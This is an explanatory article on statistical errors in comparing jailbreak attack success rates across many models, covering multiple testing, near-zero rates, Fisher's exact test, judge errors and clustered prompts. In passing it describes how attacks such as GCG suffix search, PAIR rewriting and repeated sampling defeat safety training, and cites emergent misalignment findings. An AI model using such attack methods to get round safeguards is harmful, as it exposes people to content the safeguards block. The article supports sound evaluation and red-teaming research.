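# Statistical errors in comparing many AI model configurations: multiple tests, near-zero rates and Fisher's exact test

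## What is being compared, and what a p-value says about it

An AI evaluation tests how a model behaves on a set of prompts or tasks. In one common kind of safety evaluation, the evaluator takes requests that a language model ought to refuse, wraps them in an attack meant to defeat its safety training (such as a role-play or a translation into a rare language), and counts how often the model complies. Evaluators usually test several attacks, since a model that resists one may fail to resist another, and several models, since buyers and regulators want to compare them. The result is a grid of models by attacks, with a success count in each cell and often a p-value beside it. Such grids are easy to misread, mostly because they contain many comparisons and most of the counts are close to zero.

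*Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) explains that language models are black boxes, so evaluators often have to infer a model's behaviour from a sample of the text it generates. A second sample would give a somewhat different count, so comparing configurations is a statistical problem.

### The experiment and its vocabulary

The evaluator runs each of several models under each of several attacks. A grader, either a person or another language model, marks each response as a success if it shows the behaviour the attack was meant to produce, and otherwise as a failure. The evaluator also runs each model without any attack, as a *baseline*, because some models comply with some harmful requests when simply asked, and that compliance shouldn't be attributed to the attack. The evaluator then compares the results of each attack with the same model's baseline.

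A *configuration* is one model under one condition. Its trials make up a *cell*, which the evaluator summarizes as x successes in n trials. A cell with 14 successes in 100 trials has an *attack success rate* of 14%. The evaluator uses this figure to estimate the long-run rate over all the prompts from which the 100 came.

All the sections below use the same invented example. An evaluator tests each of twelve models against five attacks, which gives 60 attack cells and 60 comparisons with a baseline. For every cell, the evaluator draws 100 prompts independently and collects one response to each. No model complies without an attack, so every baseline is 0/100. Ten attack cells have 14, 12, 11, 9, 8, 7, 7, 6, 6 and 6 successes, and the other fifty have 5 or fewer.

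Take one of the cells with 6/100. Could chance alone have put six successes there and none in the baseline? A significance test starts from a *null hypothesis*, which here is the assumption that the attack makes no difference and both cells share one success rate (3%, say, which would fit 6 successes in 200 trials). The *p-value* is the probability, if there were no difference, of data at least as extreme as those observed. For 6/100 against 0/100 it is 0.029 by Fisher's exact test, which has its own section below. Coins give a rough check. If the attack makes no difference, each of the six successes is about as likely to land in the baseline as in the attack cell, and six coins all fall on the same side with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031. (Both sides count, because six successes in the baseline and none under attack would be just as extreme.)

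The evaluator compares the p-value with a *significance level* fixed beforehand, usually 5%, and calls the difference significant if the p-value is no larger. In the example this gives:

| Successes in 100 trials | Number of attack cells | p-value against 0/100 | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.00007 | yes |
| 12 | 1 | 0.0003 | yes |
| 11 | 1 | 0.0007 | yes |
| 9 | 1 | 0.003 | yes |
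| 8 | 1 | 0.007 | yes |
| 7 | 2 | 0.014 | yes |
| 6 | 3 | 0.029 | yes |
| 5 or fewer | 50 | 0.059 or more | no |

So ten comparisons are significant when the evaluator tests them one by one.

Some of the ten may be *false positives*, significant results where no difference exists. Testing at the 5% level limits the probability of a false positive to 5% in each comparison, so 60 comparisons with useless attacks could still produce as many as three on average.

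The test can also miss a real difference. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size. Suppose a model never complies without the attack, and the attack's true success rate is 5%. The attack cell needs at least six successes in 100 trials to reach significance, so the power is only 38%. If the true rate is 10%, the power is 94%.

A *confidence interval* is a range built by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. For 6/100, a standard exact method gives 2.2% to 12.6%. Strictly, the 95% describes how the method performs over many repetitions, and this single interval either contains the true rate or doesn't. In his blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo accepts this distinction but considers it largely irrelevant to practical decisions. That seems fair for large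 samples, where, as he notes, reading the 95% as the probability that this interval contains the true rate usually leads to the same numbers as the strict reading. The choice of method matters more when the rate is near zero.

Comparing two intervals by eye is a poor substitute for a test. The same exact method gives an interval of 0% to 3.6% for the baseline of 0/100, which overlaps the interval for 6/100, but the difference between the two cells has a p-value of 0.029. According to Arawjo's post, two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, far below the usual threshold of 0.05. A reader who dismisses every difference where the intervals overlap is applying a much stricter standard than they probably intend.

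### What a p-value is not

The p-value of 0.029 was calculated by assuming that the attack does nothing, so it does not mean there is a 2.9% chance that this assumption is true. To calculate that chance, one would need to know how common working attacks were in the first place.

At the same significance level, the share of significant results that are false depends on how many of the tested attacks work. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 attacks, with 80% power and a false positive rate of exactly 5%. If 100 of the attacks have a real effect, the test detects 80 of them on average and also gives a significant result for 45 of the 900 that have none, so 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36%, are false. If 500 of the attacks have a real effect, there are 400 true findings and 25 false ones, so the false share is about 6%.

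The p-value also does not measure how large an effect is, because it depends on the number of trials as well as on the difference in success rates. Ten successes in 1,000 trials against none in 1,000 give a p-value of 0.0019, while six in 100 against none in 100 give 0.029. The first p-value is about fifteen times smaller, even though the first attack succeeds 1% of the time and the second 6%. Ranking attacks by p-value across studies of different sizes therefore partly ranks them by how many trials each study ran.

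A p-value above the significance threshold doesn't show that an attack fails. In the example, a cell with 5/100 successes has a p-value of 0.059, and one more success would have brought it to 0.029. One success is too small a difference to separate attacks that work from attacks that don't. The power calculation above also shows that with 100 trials per cell, an attack with a true success rate of 5% goes undetected in 62% of experiments. The evaluator therefore hasn't shown that the fifty configurations without a significant result are safe.

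Because of these problems, Arawjo (2026) puts the estimated difference and its confidence interval first in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. His software package for AI evaluations, evalstats, still prints p-values because many researchers and publication venues expect them. That order makes sense for a grid of attacks, because "six percentage points, with an interval" tells a reader how large the difference is and how uncertain the estimate is, while "significant" does not. The p-value can be reported alongside them.

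### How often evaluations report uncertainty

Most published benchmarks come with none of these quantities. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a benchmark (a set of tasks with a scoring rule) for language models. They selected these from 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, using a keyword search, screening by a language model, and review by 29 experts. Of the 445 papers, 16.0% (about 71) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare their results.

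The 16% figure has become a standard citation, but papers that cite it tend to omit its limits. Two reviewers independently read a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement across all the categorical questions averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the 16% is approximate. Bean and colleagues also note that their search missed benchmarks that industry laboratories released without peer review. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, so the figure is indirect evidence about grids of attacks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, repeats the 16% but concludes only that many comparisons lack the analysis a strong claim needs, not that all reported differences between models are noise. In the running example, 14/100 against 0/100 would be hard to dismiss even if the evaluator had reported no p-value.

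Industry charts sometimes carry error bars, but readers may not know what the bars mean. In his post, Arawjo looked at recent charts with error bars and found that almost all showed one *standard error* either side of the result or had no clear label. The standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary if one repeated the experiment. Such a bar covers the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to assume that it almost certainly does. For the cell with 14/100, the bar runs from 10.5% to 17.5%, while the exact 95% interval is about twice as wide, from 7.9% to 22.4%. The one exception he found was METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, which plots labelled 95% intervals.

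On 30 January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. In its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST described the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and invited comments until 31 March. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, CAISI recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors, qualify their claims, and not extend a result beyond the scope of the benchmark.

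Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes how the draft separates the randomness in a model's responses to a given prompt from the variation that comes from choosing some prompts out of all those the evaluator might have used. The draft also warns that the analysis may leave out other factors, such as the format of the prompt, which can shift results at random or systematically. The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and make repeated runs of each task a basic requirement. In their own work they run each task five times to distinguish a system that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably. The running example has only one response per prompt, so the two sources of variation in its counts cannot be separated.

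The draft lets evaluators report either confidence intervals or standard errors. Either is fine for a benchmark score of 60% on a thousand questions, but the choice matters more in this example, where every baseline is 0/100. The usual formula for the standard error of a rate gives exactly zero for such a cell, so an evaluator could follow the recommendation and still report no uncertainty about the baselines.

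NIST's Keller, Steed and Bergman observe in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a CAISI blog post, that many reports ignore uncertainty when they compare models. They list as an open question how a procedure for comparing multiple models should differ from one for testing a single model. A later section covers AI 800-3, a publication on statistical models for benchmark results that NIST announced in *New Report*. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

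International guidance stops at about the same place. In July 2026, the evaluation bodies of nine countries and the European Union built on the NIST draft with a document for outside evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) ties the number of test items to statistical power and advises evaluators to weigh power against cost. But it doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it also leaves out red-team testing, the adversarial probing that includes most attack grids. Arawjo complains that official calls for confidence intervals often don't recommend methods, and that existing concrete advice mostly assumes large benchmarks. The complaint is reasonable for an evaluator with 60 cells of 100 trials.

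### What the ten significant results leave open

The count of ten depends on several assumptions. The example meets some of them by construction, and a published grid may not. The sections below take up these questions in order:

1. Do the success rates measure the same thing? If the grader was more lenient with one attack than with another, or with the attacks than with the baseline, a difference in rates may be a difference in grading.
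2. Are 100 responses really 100 independent observations? In the example they are. Twenty prompts with five responses each would also fill a cell with 100 trials.
3. How high could the true rate be in a cell with 0/100, or with two or three successes?
4. How does Fisher's exact test behave at counts this low, and would another test have drawn the line somewhere other than between five successes and six?
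5. How many of the ten results remain once the evaluator allows for having made 60 comparisons?
6. Can one statistical model of the whole grid get more out of the data than 60 separate tests?
7. How many trials would the evaluator have needed to detect the effects that matter, and what must a report contain for a reader to check the answer?

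## Checking that the success rates measure the same thing

A significance test doesn't check whether "success" was defined the same way in both sets of trials. If it meant one thing for the attack and another for the baseline, the difference between 6/100 and 0/100 could come entirely from the definitions, even if it isn't due to chance. Running more trials doesn't fix this, because it only gives stronger evidence that the two rates differ.

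In the NeurIPS 2025 position paper *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken comparing attack success rates that measure different things to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Adding patients would not make that comparison valid. The paper argues that to say which underlying probability an attack success rate estimates, an evaluator has to specify what counts as a success, which population of requests the test prompts represent, what the attacker may do, and how several attempts at one request combine into a single outcome.

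They then give two conditions that together make a comparison of rates meaningful. The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*), and the recorded rates must estimate those probabilities accurately (*measurement validity*). Readers often can't check even the first condition, because many of the reviewed papers define the rate ambiguously and leave its computation out of the released code.

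### How many attempts the attacker gets

Many attack papers count a request as broken if any one of several attempts at it succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1% this grows quickly:

| Attempts at one request | Probability of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
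| 50 | 39.5% |
| 392 | 98% |

The figure of 392 comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues. Their attack samples 392 responses to each request (eight under each of 49 settings for generating text) and uses a scoring model to pick the most promising one. They reported a success rate of 89% on a Llama 2 chat model, compared with 31% for GCG, an older attack that searches for a string of odd characters to append to the request. But GCG got only one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the two rates don't show which attack is more effective, and suggest giving GCG 392 attempts as well, using the strings it tries during its search.

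The formula applies to one request at a time. If every request has a 1% chance of success per attempt, about 98% of requests will succeed at least once in 392 attempts. If 1% of requests succeed every time and the rest never do, the single-attempt rate is also 1%, but only 1% of requests will succeed in 392 attempts. So nobody can convert a published best-of-392 rate into a single-attempt rate without the results of the individual attempts.

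Chouldechova and colleagues took 100 requests from the 2023 study and collected 49 responses to each one under all 49 settings. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, while others went from practically no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 attempts.

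Allowing more attempts under attack than in the baseline can make a useless attack look significant. Suppose a model complies with each request 1% of the time, with or without the attack, and the evaluator allows ten attempts per request under attack but only one in the baseline. With 100 requests in each condition, the model would be expected to comply with about 10 under attack and 1 in the baseline. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.0097 for those counts.

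For a fair comparison, the baseline needs the same number of attempts as the attacks. One large study of 17 attacks allowed each attack about 50 attempts per request but reported a single-attempt baseline, which was 31% for the 7B Llama 2 chat model. Chouldechova and colleagues reran that baseline, still without any attack, with 50 attempts at a high temperature and got 83%. The best of the 17 attacks had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The rerun used a different judge from the original study, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable, and an attacker who can't set the temperature might do worse. Still, repeated attempts could account for most of the best attack's apparent advantage over the baseline.

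Evaluators often stop working on a request at its first success, to save money. This doesn't change the share of requests broken, because later attempts can't undo a success, but it does distort any rate per attempt. Suppose 50 of 100 requests succeed on half of all attempts, the other 50 never succeed, and the limit is ten attempts per request. The evaluator breaks about 50 requests, making roughly 100 attempts on the first group and 500 on the second. A paper could then report any of three figures as its attack success rate: the share of requests broken (50%), successes per attempt (50/600, or 8%), or the average chance of success on a first attempt (25%).

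*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing attacks at either the same budget or the same success rate. Counting attempts isn't always enough to match budgets. With default settings, GCG tests a single final prompt but needs about 256,000 passes through the model to find it. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, needs at most 60 responses from the target. Which attack uses less of the attacker's budget depends on whether computing power or queries to the target are more limited.

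A red team that only wants to know whether a model can ever produce a harmful answer doesn't need the success rates to measure the same thing, because one real success in 392 attempts shows that it can.

### Differences in prompts and settings

The requests also have to match. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests from larger public sets, often with little or no explanation of how the researchers chose them. If one evaluation used only the hard requests and another used a random sample, their rates differ for that reason alone. Comparisons between topics have the same problem. A model that complies more often with requests about adult content than with requests about crime may have been given easier requests on the first topic.

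Even if every model gets the same requests, success rates are a poor measure of safety when some of the requests are harmless. The study of 17 attacks used 160 requests meant to violate providers' usage policies, and some categories had baseline success rates of 80% to 94%. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests, they found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven arguably would, and answering two clearly would not. A model that answers harmless questions gets a worse safety score on such a set than one that refuses them.

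Technical settings also affect the success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against the 8B version of Llama 3.1 with several reasonable choices of message format, numerical precision and character filter. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). An evaluator who compares their own attack's measured rate with a rival's published rate could therefore find a 14-point difference that comes from the setup.

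In the running example every cell draws its requests from the same pool and allows one attempt per request. That leaves the grading.

### Judge errors when successes are rare

Few evaluators can pay people to read every response, so most use an automated judge, either a language model or a set of keyword rules. Let t be the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags as successes. If the true rate is r, the expected observed rate is

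observed rate = t × r + f × (1 − r).

Suppose the true success rate is 0.5%, and the judge flags 90% of real successes (t) and 1% of failures (f). Real successes then contribute 0.45 percentage points to the observed rate and wrongly flagged failures contribute 0.995, so the observed rate is about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate. Only 31% of the flagged responses are real successes, even though the judge grades 99% of all responses correctly. With a true rate of 50%, the same judge would give an observed rate of 45.5%, and 99% of its flags would be right. A good score on a validation set full of successes is therefore weak evidence that the judge can be trusted in a cell with a near-zero rate.

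Wrong flags also accumulate over attempts. Beyer and colleagues point out that this favours attacks that are repeated until the judge reports a success. If f = 1% and errors are independent, a judge would report at least one success in 98% of series of 392 attempts against a model that never complies. The real figure is likely lower, because a judge probably treats similar responses to the same request alike, but it could still be far above 1%.

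### When the judge errs more on one side

If t and f are the same in both cells, the comparison is still usable. Equal true rates give equal observed rates on average, and any real difference is multiplied by t − f, which makes it smaller. A judge whose errors depend on the model or the attack is a more serious problem.

Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example with two models that both have a true success rate of 50%. The judge grades 80% of each model's responses correctly. For model A, it marks 76% of successes and 16% of failures as successes, which gives an observed rate of 46%. For model B, the figures are 90% and 30%, which gives an observed rate of 60%. With 200 responses per model, that gap has a p-value of about 0.007. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy for each model would not have exposed the problem, because it is the same for both.

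When success rates are near zero, smaller judge errors can produce a significant difference. Suppose an attack in the running example makes a model ramble without ever complying, and the judge wrongly flags 7% of the rambling responses but none of the plain refusals in the baseline. The expected result is 7/100 against 0/100, which has a p-value of 0.014, and the experiment has a 71% chance of reaching significance. With 1,000 responses per cell, wrongly flagging 1% is enough, because the expected result is then ten flags against none, with a p-value of 0.0019.

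The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges on 5.27 million responses and found that the measured success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models.

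In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in Garak, an open-source program that sends known attacks to a model and reports how many succeed. They ran 25 categories of attack against three models, with up to 100 prompts per category and three repetitions, and collected about 23,000 responses. They graded each response with both Garak's own judges, which are mostly keyword or pattern rules, and the language model Grok 4.1. The two gradings disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Even 5% disagreement is a lot in the running example, where a single success separates a significant cell from one that isn't.

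To see which grading was better, Erez and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.2, grade responses in the 22 unstable categories. Grok agreed with GPT-5.2 on 89% of responses and Garak's judges agreed with it on 72%, although Garak's judges agreed with it more often than Grok did in four categories. These figures measure agreement with a language model rather than accuracy, and GPT-5.2 may share some of Grok's mistakes. As a check, one author labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%.

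The paper also reports that success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the judge. Each range extends above and below the observed rate by the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. The rate would move that far only if all the disagreements went the same way, so the 33 points are better read as an upper limit.

An automated judge can agree well with people, as researchers often report in its defence, and still produce many false positives. Arawjo simulated experiments with no true difference and ran standard tests on the raw judge scores. For ratings on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when agreement between judge and humans was between 0.80 and 0.90 (1 is perfect), a range researchers usually call "almost perfect". For success-or-failure labels, higher agreement reduced the risk, but at 0.81 about 37% of the tests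 were still significant, when 5% should have been.

The 37% depends on the biases he built into the simulated judges, so it isn't a forecast for any particular evaluation. With unbiased judges, the rate stayed at 5% at every level of agreement. Agreement scores mostly reflect how many errors a judge makes, but a comparison goes wrong when those errors fall more heavily on one side.

### Correcting the rates

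If the evaluator knows t and f, the equation above can be solved for the true rate:

corrected rate = (observed rate − f) / (t − f).

With the earlier numbers, (1.445% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) recovers the original 0.5%. If the judge's error rates differ between models or attacks, the evaluator needs separate values of t and f for each.

The correction becomes unreliable when rates are near zero. A cell with no flags in 100 responses gets a corrected rate of −1.1%. If the true rate is zero and f is 1%, this happens in 37% of cells. Replacing negative values with zero is reasonable for a single cell, but it makes an average over many cells too high.

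Uncertainty about f is a bigger problem. Suppose people check 200 failures and find that the judge wrongly flagged two as successes. The estimate of f is 1%, but its 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 3.6%. Across that interval, the corrected value of an observed 1.445% success rate ranges from about 1.5% to below zero. The correction removes the bias on average, but the evaluator still can't tell whether the attack ever works.

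Arawjo recommends *prediction-powered inference*, which estimates the judge's bias from a random sample of the study's own responses. In its simplest form, the evaluator adds the average difference between human and judge labels in the sample to the judge's rate over all responses. For example, if the judge flags 9% of all responses, but flags 10% of the sample while people flag 6% of it, the corrected rate is 5%. The p-value and interval then include the uncertainty from the small sample, which a plain subtraction would ignore. He advises drawing at least 30 responses at random from every condition, and his software won't run the correction with fewer than 15. The sample must also exclude any responses that the researcher used to tune the judge.

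He demonstrates the method on 860 student essays about four topics, which six language models graded for quality. The models' average score had an agreement of 0.66 with human ratings, which is conventionally called "substantial". A test on the models' raw scores found a difference between topics (p = 0.00019), but the trained human raters' scores for the same essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). With 30 human labels per topic, the corrected test gave p = 0.31. When he repeated the correction with 300 different random samples of labels, the test found a significant difference in 5% of them.

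A grid of attacks is a harder case than essay scores, because success counts near zero vary much less. In a cell with a true rate of 1%, a random sample of 30 responses contains no real success 74% of the time. The judge and the human will then often agree on all 30, and the correction will treat the judge as perfect. Arawjo acknowledges this problem and suggests adding two invented responses per condition to the labelled sample, one that the judge wrongly flags and one that it misses. Labelling also takes considerable work. The running example has 72 cells including the baselines, so 30 labels in each would mean reading 2,160 responses.

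When successes are rare, it is usually better to read every flagged response. Beyer and colleagues recommend this particularly for attacks with many attempts. In the running example, the ten significant cells contain 86 successes and the other fifty contain at most 250, so a person would have to read at most 336 of the 6,000 responses, ideally without knowing which attack produced them. With the wrong flags removed, a true rate of 0.5% and a judge that catches 90% of successes, the evaluator would report 0.45% on average instead of 1.4%.

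Reading the flagged responses can't recover successes that the judge missed. These misses matter most when an attack changes the form of the answer, for example by translating it into a rare language that the judge handles poorly. A random sample of unflagged responses would contain too few successes to reveal these misses, so the evaluator should give the judge a set of clearly compliant answers in that language and count how many it flags.

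## Deciding what counts as one independent observation

Fisher's exact test, the chi-squared test (its large-sample counterpart) and the standard confidence intervals for a rate all assume that the trials in a cell are independent: once the overall rate is known, one trial's outcome doesn't help predict another's. A hundred prompts drawn separately from a large pool meet this condition, but five responses to one prompt usually don't, because a prompt that has made the model fail once is more likely than the average prompt to do so again.

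Dependence is easiest to spot in repeated responses to the same prompt. Benchmark authors also write many prompts from a few templates, and Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that responses to prompts from the same template are correlated. Several runs of one agent task share whatever makes that task easy or hard. If a human red-teamer sends a hundred probes and adapts each one to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial. A second trial would need a different operator or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

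In a variation on the running example, each cell has 20 prompts with five responses each. An attack succeeds every time on two of the prompts and never on the other 18, and the baseline has no successes. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.0015 if each response counts as an observation (10/100 against 0/100), but 0.49 if each prompt does (2/20 against 0/20). When counting by prompt, the attack would have to succeed on five of the 20 prompts to reach significance (p = 0.047).

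The p-value for responses depends heavily on how often the evaluator repeats each prompt:

| Responses per prompt | Successes counted by response | Fisher p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/20 against 0/20 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 4/40 against 0/40 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 6/60 against 0/60 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 10/100 against 0/100 | 0.0015 |
| 10 | 20/200 against 0/200 | 0.000001 |

The same two prompts break in every row. An evaluator who counts each response as an independent observation could make the p-value as small as they like by sampling more responses to the same prompts.

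Counting each response as an independent observation also produces false positives. Suppose an attack has no effect, and 5% of the prompts in a pool always make the model comply while the rest never do. The evaluator draws 20 prompts for the attack and another 20 for the baseline, and collects five responses to each prompt. Fisher's test on the responses is then significant at the 5% level about 25% of the time.

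### These prompts, or prompts of this kind

The right unit depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. If the claim is only about the 20 prompts used in the attack, and the baseline used the same 20, each response can count as one observation, provided the model generated each one afresh. The evaluator should then compare the two conditions prompt by prompt. On each of the two broken prompts, all five attack responses were successes and none of the five baseline responses were. If the attack made no difference, this split would have a probability of 1 in 252 for one prompt and 1 in 63,504 for both. Doubling the second probability to include the opposite result gives 0.00003, so the attack almost certainly works on these two prompts.

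A claim about prompts of this kind treats the 20 as a sample, and a sample of 20 gives little information about the rest. The exact 95% interval for 2/20 runs from 1.2% to 31.7%. If an attack can only make a model more compliant, two broken prompts prove that it works on some requests. The p-value of 0.49 comes from a test of whether the average rates are equal over all such prompts, which they could be if the attack backfired on others. Even if the attack never backfires, it could break one request in fifty or one in four.

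*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the NIST draft's two sources of variation *prediction noise*, which is the randomness in a model's answers, and *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. An evaluator needs to account only for prediction noise if only the specific questions matter, as in a driving test whose questions are public. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a safety method with a similarly narrow aim, in which the evaluator samples identical or slightly altered prompts many times to estimate how often a model fails on them.

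Most published claims extend beyond the prompts tested. "Model A resists this attack better than model B" also covers requests that nobody has tested yet, so data noise, the variation due to which prompts were chosen, matters too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore models a benchmark's questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen set. This is an idealisation, because few benchmark authors draw questions at random, but it makes the prompt the independent unit.

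The choice of prompts can greatly change the measured rate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues on models that became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. Collecting more responses to the eight questions would have made the 20% estimate more precise, but would not have moved it closer to 6%.

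Kaur's example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows how a published figure can leave the unit unclear. The card reports four cases, on 328 prompts, in which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is a rate per prompt, with an exact interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters most to them, and it can't be calculated from the card.

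When a claim is about language models in general, the unit of observation is the model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that responses from a single model aren't independent observations and that treating them as independent makes false positives more likely. The running example has 6,000 attack responses but only twelve models, and perhaps fewer than twelve independent observations if several models share a developer.

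### What a repeated response is worth

The usual measure of the information lost to repetition is the *design effect*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's work on surveys in 1965 and defines it as the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if all the observations were independent. For m responses per prompt it is

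design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between prompts.

The formula follows from adding up variances. The sum of m independent responses has m times the variance of one response. If the responses are correlated, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds another ρ times the variance of one response. Dividing the total by the variance of the independent sum gives 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

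With five responses per prompt and ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 3.4, so 100 responses carry about as much information as 29 independent ones. Confidence intervals widen by the square root of the design effect, here a factor of about 1.8. In the example with two broken prompts, every prompt gives the same result each time, so ρ = 1, the design effect is 5, and the 100 responses carry as much information as 20 independent ones.

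Collecting more responses per prompt soon stops helping, because one prompt can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent observations. At ρ = 0.6, 20 prompts are worth at most about 33 independent responses, however many the evaluator collects.

Measured correlations vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name particular individuals, found a correlation of 0.258 between responses to the same prompt. With 20 responses per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 responses carried as much information as 407 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times each. On one benchmark, the correlation between ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Asking one judge about the same response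 ten times is likely to add similarly little information.

At temperature 0, repeated runs can be nearly identical. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, has 225 short scenarios. Counting every run separately would have given 6,750 observations and understated the standard errors by a factor of about 5.5, so the benchmark treats each scenario as one observation. This reduces statistical power, and detecting a difference of three percentage points would typically take about 1,000 scenarios.

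Even a small correlation matters when the groups are large. In Kaur's example, 25 prompts per template with a correlation of only 0.1 again produce a design effect of 3.4. But the correction makes almost no difference when prompts rarely repeat. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) studied Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, and found that allowing for correlation within prompts left the standard errors practically unchanged (a median ratio of 1.000).

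Near-zero rates make ρ hard to estimate. A cell with no successes gives no information about it, and a cell with successes on only two prompts gives very little. The evaluator can use an estimate from cells with more successes, or assume ρ = 1 and count each prompt as one observation. Counting prompts is the cautious choice, but it requires a rule for scoring a prompt when, for example, two of its five responses succeed. If one successful response is enough, the result is a best-of-five rate and must be compared with a best-of-five baseline.

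The effective sample size can't go straight into Fisher's test or an exact interval, because both need whole-number counts and 2.9 successes in 29.4 trials isn't one. Kaur advises against using it in exact intervals and recommends a *beta-binomial* model instead, which lets the success rate vary from prompt to prompt.

### Clustered standard errors and resampling

Miller's alternative is a *clustered standard error*, which needs no separate estimate of ρ. For prompts as the clusters, the calculation has four steps:

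1. Score each response 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and subtract the cell's overall rate.
2. Add up these deviations within each prompt.
3. Square the sum for each prompt and add the squares.
4. Take the square root and divide by the total number of responses.

If responses to the same prompt tend to agree, their deviations have the same sign and the sums become large. In the cell with 10/100, the sum is 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 for each of the two broken prompts and 5 × (−0.1) = −0.5 for each of the other 18. The squares of these sums add up to 45, so the standard error is √45/100, or 6.7 percentage points, compared with 3.0 from the usual formula.

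Miller computed clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks several questions about each reading passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 and the naive one 0.44. This ratio of about three corresponds to a design effect of about nine. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

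*Cluster resampling*, also called the cluster bootstrap, estimates the same uncertainty by simulation. The evaluator draws 20 prompts at random from the 20 in the cell, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. All of a prompt's responses are included each time it is drawn. The evaluator recalculates the success rate, repeats the procedure thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This also works for quantities whose uncertainty has no simple formula, such as a model's rank.

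*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) used resampling to check a ranking of eight models by how consistently they analysed the structure of a prompt. The two worst models kept their places in 99% and 86% of the resamples, but the top two did so in 68% each, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. The ranking was therefore reliable for the worst model but not for the best.

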